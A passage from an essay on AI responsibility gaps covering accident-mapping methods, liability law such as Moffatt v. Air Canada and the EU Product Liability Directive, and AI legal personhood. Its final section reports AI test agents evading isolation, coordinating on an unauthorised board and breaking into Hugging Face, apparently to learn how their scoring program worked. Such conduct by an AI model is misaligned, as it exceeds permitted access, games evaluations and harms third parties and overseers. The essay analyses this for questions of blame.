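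A defender of the gap can also say that Goetze has not closed it. If a harm is nobody's fault, an apology from the engineers does not change that, and an army could not try a volunteer for a war crime that she did not commit. Goetze would probably accept this, since his aim is to explain what people owe when nobody is to blame. A more practical worry is that little happens to engineers who refuse to do what they owe. Discussing codes of conduct, Goetze points out that a professional association can expel a programmer but cannot stop her from practising, whereas the nurse could lose her licence. The same limit applies to the duties he describes.

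Engineers may also be the wrong people to focus on, since their employers usually decide what to sell and when. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Mapping who did what

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) offer a method for examining particular accidents. They diagram the events that led to the harm, then use a version of Hart's list to ask who was responsible for each event and in what sense.

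Porter and colleagues give the example of a crewless cargo ship. An operator on shore sees that it will hit another vessel, but he loses the connection before he can change its course, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. In heavy rain, and with salt on the poorly maintained cameras, the software cannot identify the other vessel in time. The ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die. Porter and colleagues first record the causes, then add the duties of the operator, the communications provider, the ship's owner and the manufacturers, and only then consider who may be liable or morally responsible. For instance, they ask when engineers have done enough to make such a system safe, given that no amount of training will let it recognise every obstacle.

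The order matters because people tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent. But she was the only one to face criminal liability, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures at the company. People in her position have been called "liability sinks" and "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the consequences of a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

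To guard against this, Porter and colleagues ask whether a duty was clear, suited to the situation, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. Suppose the hospital had told one nurse to supervise 40 pump agents overnight while looking after her own patients. She would have had a duty to catch the rate of 50, but nobody could have reliably fulfilled it. The manager who gave her that duty would have more to answer for than she would.

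The method is good at finding responsible people whom a hasty investigation would miss, but it cannot show that someone is always responsible. Porter and colleagues count an actor as morally responsible only if it caused the event, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If nobody involved met all three conditions, the diagram would show a gap. Porter and colleagues say that responsibility must lead back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate", but Matthias and Sparrow hold that in some cases it does. Porter and colleagues also rule out the AI system itself because they think it cannot choose to act otherwise, which List disputes in his account of free will.

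### How the law chooses who pays

Courts have to decide cases before this dispute is settled, and they often can, because the law can require someone to pay for a harm without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Under strict liability, for example, a farmer may have to pay for the damage his cattle do on a neighbour's land even if he was careful. Goetze objects that this solves the wrong problem, because it leaves open what the neighbour should think of the farmer. That is true, but for an injured patient who needs expensive care, the most urgent problem is paying for it, and strict liability can solve that.

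In the best-known case on the subject, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he sought a refund, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

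The tribunal found the company at fault for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. It did not have to decide which employee had been careless, or whether anyone there deserved resentment. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how little a judge may need to say to reject the claim that a machine acted alone.

California has put a similar rule into a statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that someone else shares the fault, or that it could not have foreseen the harm, and a developer may still win on that last ground.

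The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, depends less on foresight. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely. When judging whether a product was defective, the court also considers the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer.

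The patient with brain damage could therefore have a claim against the pump agent's vendor even if every engineer there had been careful. But a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses like the cost of an air fare.

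All three rules concern attribution by others, and they usually place responsibility on a company that can pay. Sparrow could accept them all without changing his argument, because a payment would not satisfy relatives who want to know who decided to kill the soldiers and why.

### Whether AI should be a legal person

Air Canada's argument failed partly because there was no separate legal entity that could take on the debt. According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and most legal scholars who have considered the matter want to keep it that way. But a legal person need not be human or have a mind. Companies, for example, are legal persons that can own property, make contracts and appear in court.

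Those who favour legal personality for AI can therefore set aside the question of whether machines understand or feel anything. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines, which are meant to avoid disputes about mind and body. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Commission did not adopt the idea. The main attraction of legal personality is that a victim would have a single defendant with its own funds, without having to find out which of a dozen companies made the decisive mistake. The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues is a version of this idea that also aims to influence the AI systems themselves.

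The main danger of making AI systems legal persons is that owners would use them to avoid their own debts. If the law had recognised Air Canada's chatbot as a person, the passenger might have had to sue a defendant with no money. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every AI person to hold enough money or insurance, but they could just as well require the airline to insure itself, without creating a new kind of person. A company would also have less reason to test its products if it could pass the cost of accidents to an entity it had created.

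Sparrow observes that an army could dock an AI's wages, restrict its movements or destroy it, but that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. Arbel and colleagues could reply that a fine can influence a system that needs money for its goals, whether or not it suffers. This would be deterrence rather than punishment in Sparrow's sense, but deterrence is a large part of what people want from the law. A fine would work only if the legal person included the systems that made the decision, and determining that depends on the unsolved problem of how to count AI agents.

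Legal personality is therefore of little use when the victim can sue a company that is able to pay, as in the airline and pump cases. It would be more useful for the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine, because the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About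 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

Any one agent's contribution is hard to assess. If a single agent had stayed out, the other 700 or so would probably still have succeeded, so most agents that took part are unlikely to pass the but-for test. Their degrees of responsibility could be very small on Chockler and Halpern's measure. An agent that found a way in would matter more than one that repeated what others had done, and some of the 500 that did not join may have helped by posting something useful on the board. OpenAI's decisions are easier to assess. If it had not run the test, or had kept the agents properly isolated, the attack would not have happened in this way. The people who set up the test may therefore have made more difference than almost any of the agents, although they chose none of the agents' actions.

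This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for a gap. The agents acted in ways their makers had not authorised, but investigators still had human choices to examine. Whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame depends on how likely the isolation was to fail, given what the staff knew, and on how difficult or expensive it would have been for them to test it better.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. He did not need to know which agents had done what, or whether any of them still existed, because OpenAI still existed and he could question it. An investigation of this kind can also extend to the managers who approved the test. If investigators blamed only the engineer who had configured the isolation, Porter and colleagues' criteria would help determine whether she had become a liability sink.

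OpenAI responded to the attack by identifying its own agents as the probable attackers and publishing its findings. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. A pause sets back a company's work, so it is better evidence of self-attribution than an apology would be. But a company may also pause to reassure customers or forestall regulation. In the terms of Goetze's earlier paper, OpenAI's steps look like fulfilling obligations, which a company can do without accepting that it was at fault.

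METR's finding about the scoring program concerns what the agents were trying to achieve. An agent can have an aim, and even describe it accurately, without seeing itself as responsible for the result. Staying out of the attack would not show self-attribution either, since the agent would have no part in the attack to take responsibility for. Joining the attack and then alerting OpenAI's staff would be better evidence, but as with the pump agent, the agent might have raised the same alarm if others had carried out the attack.
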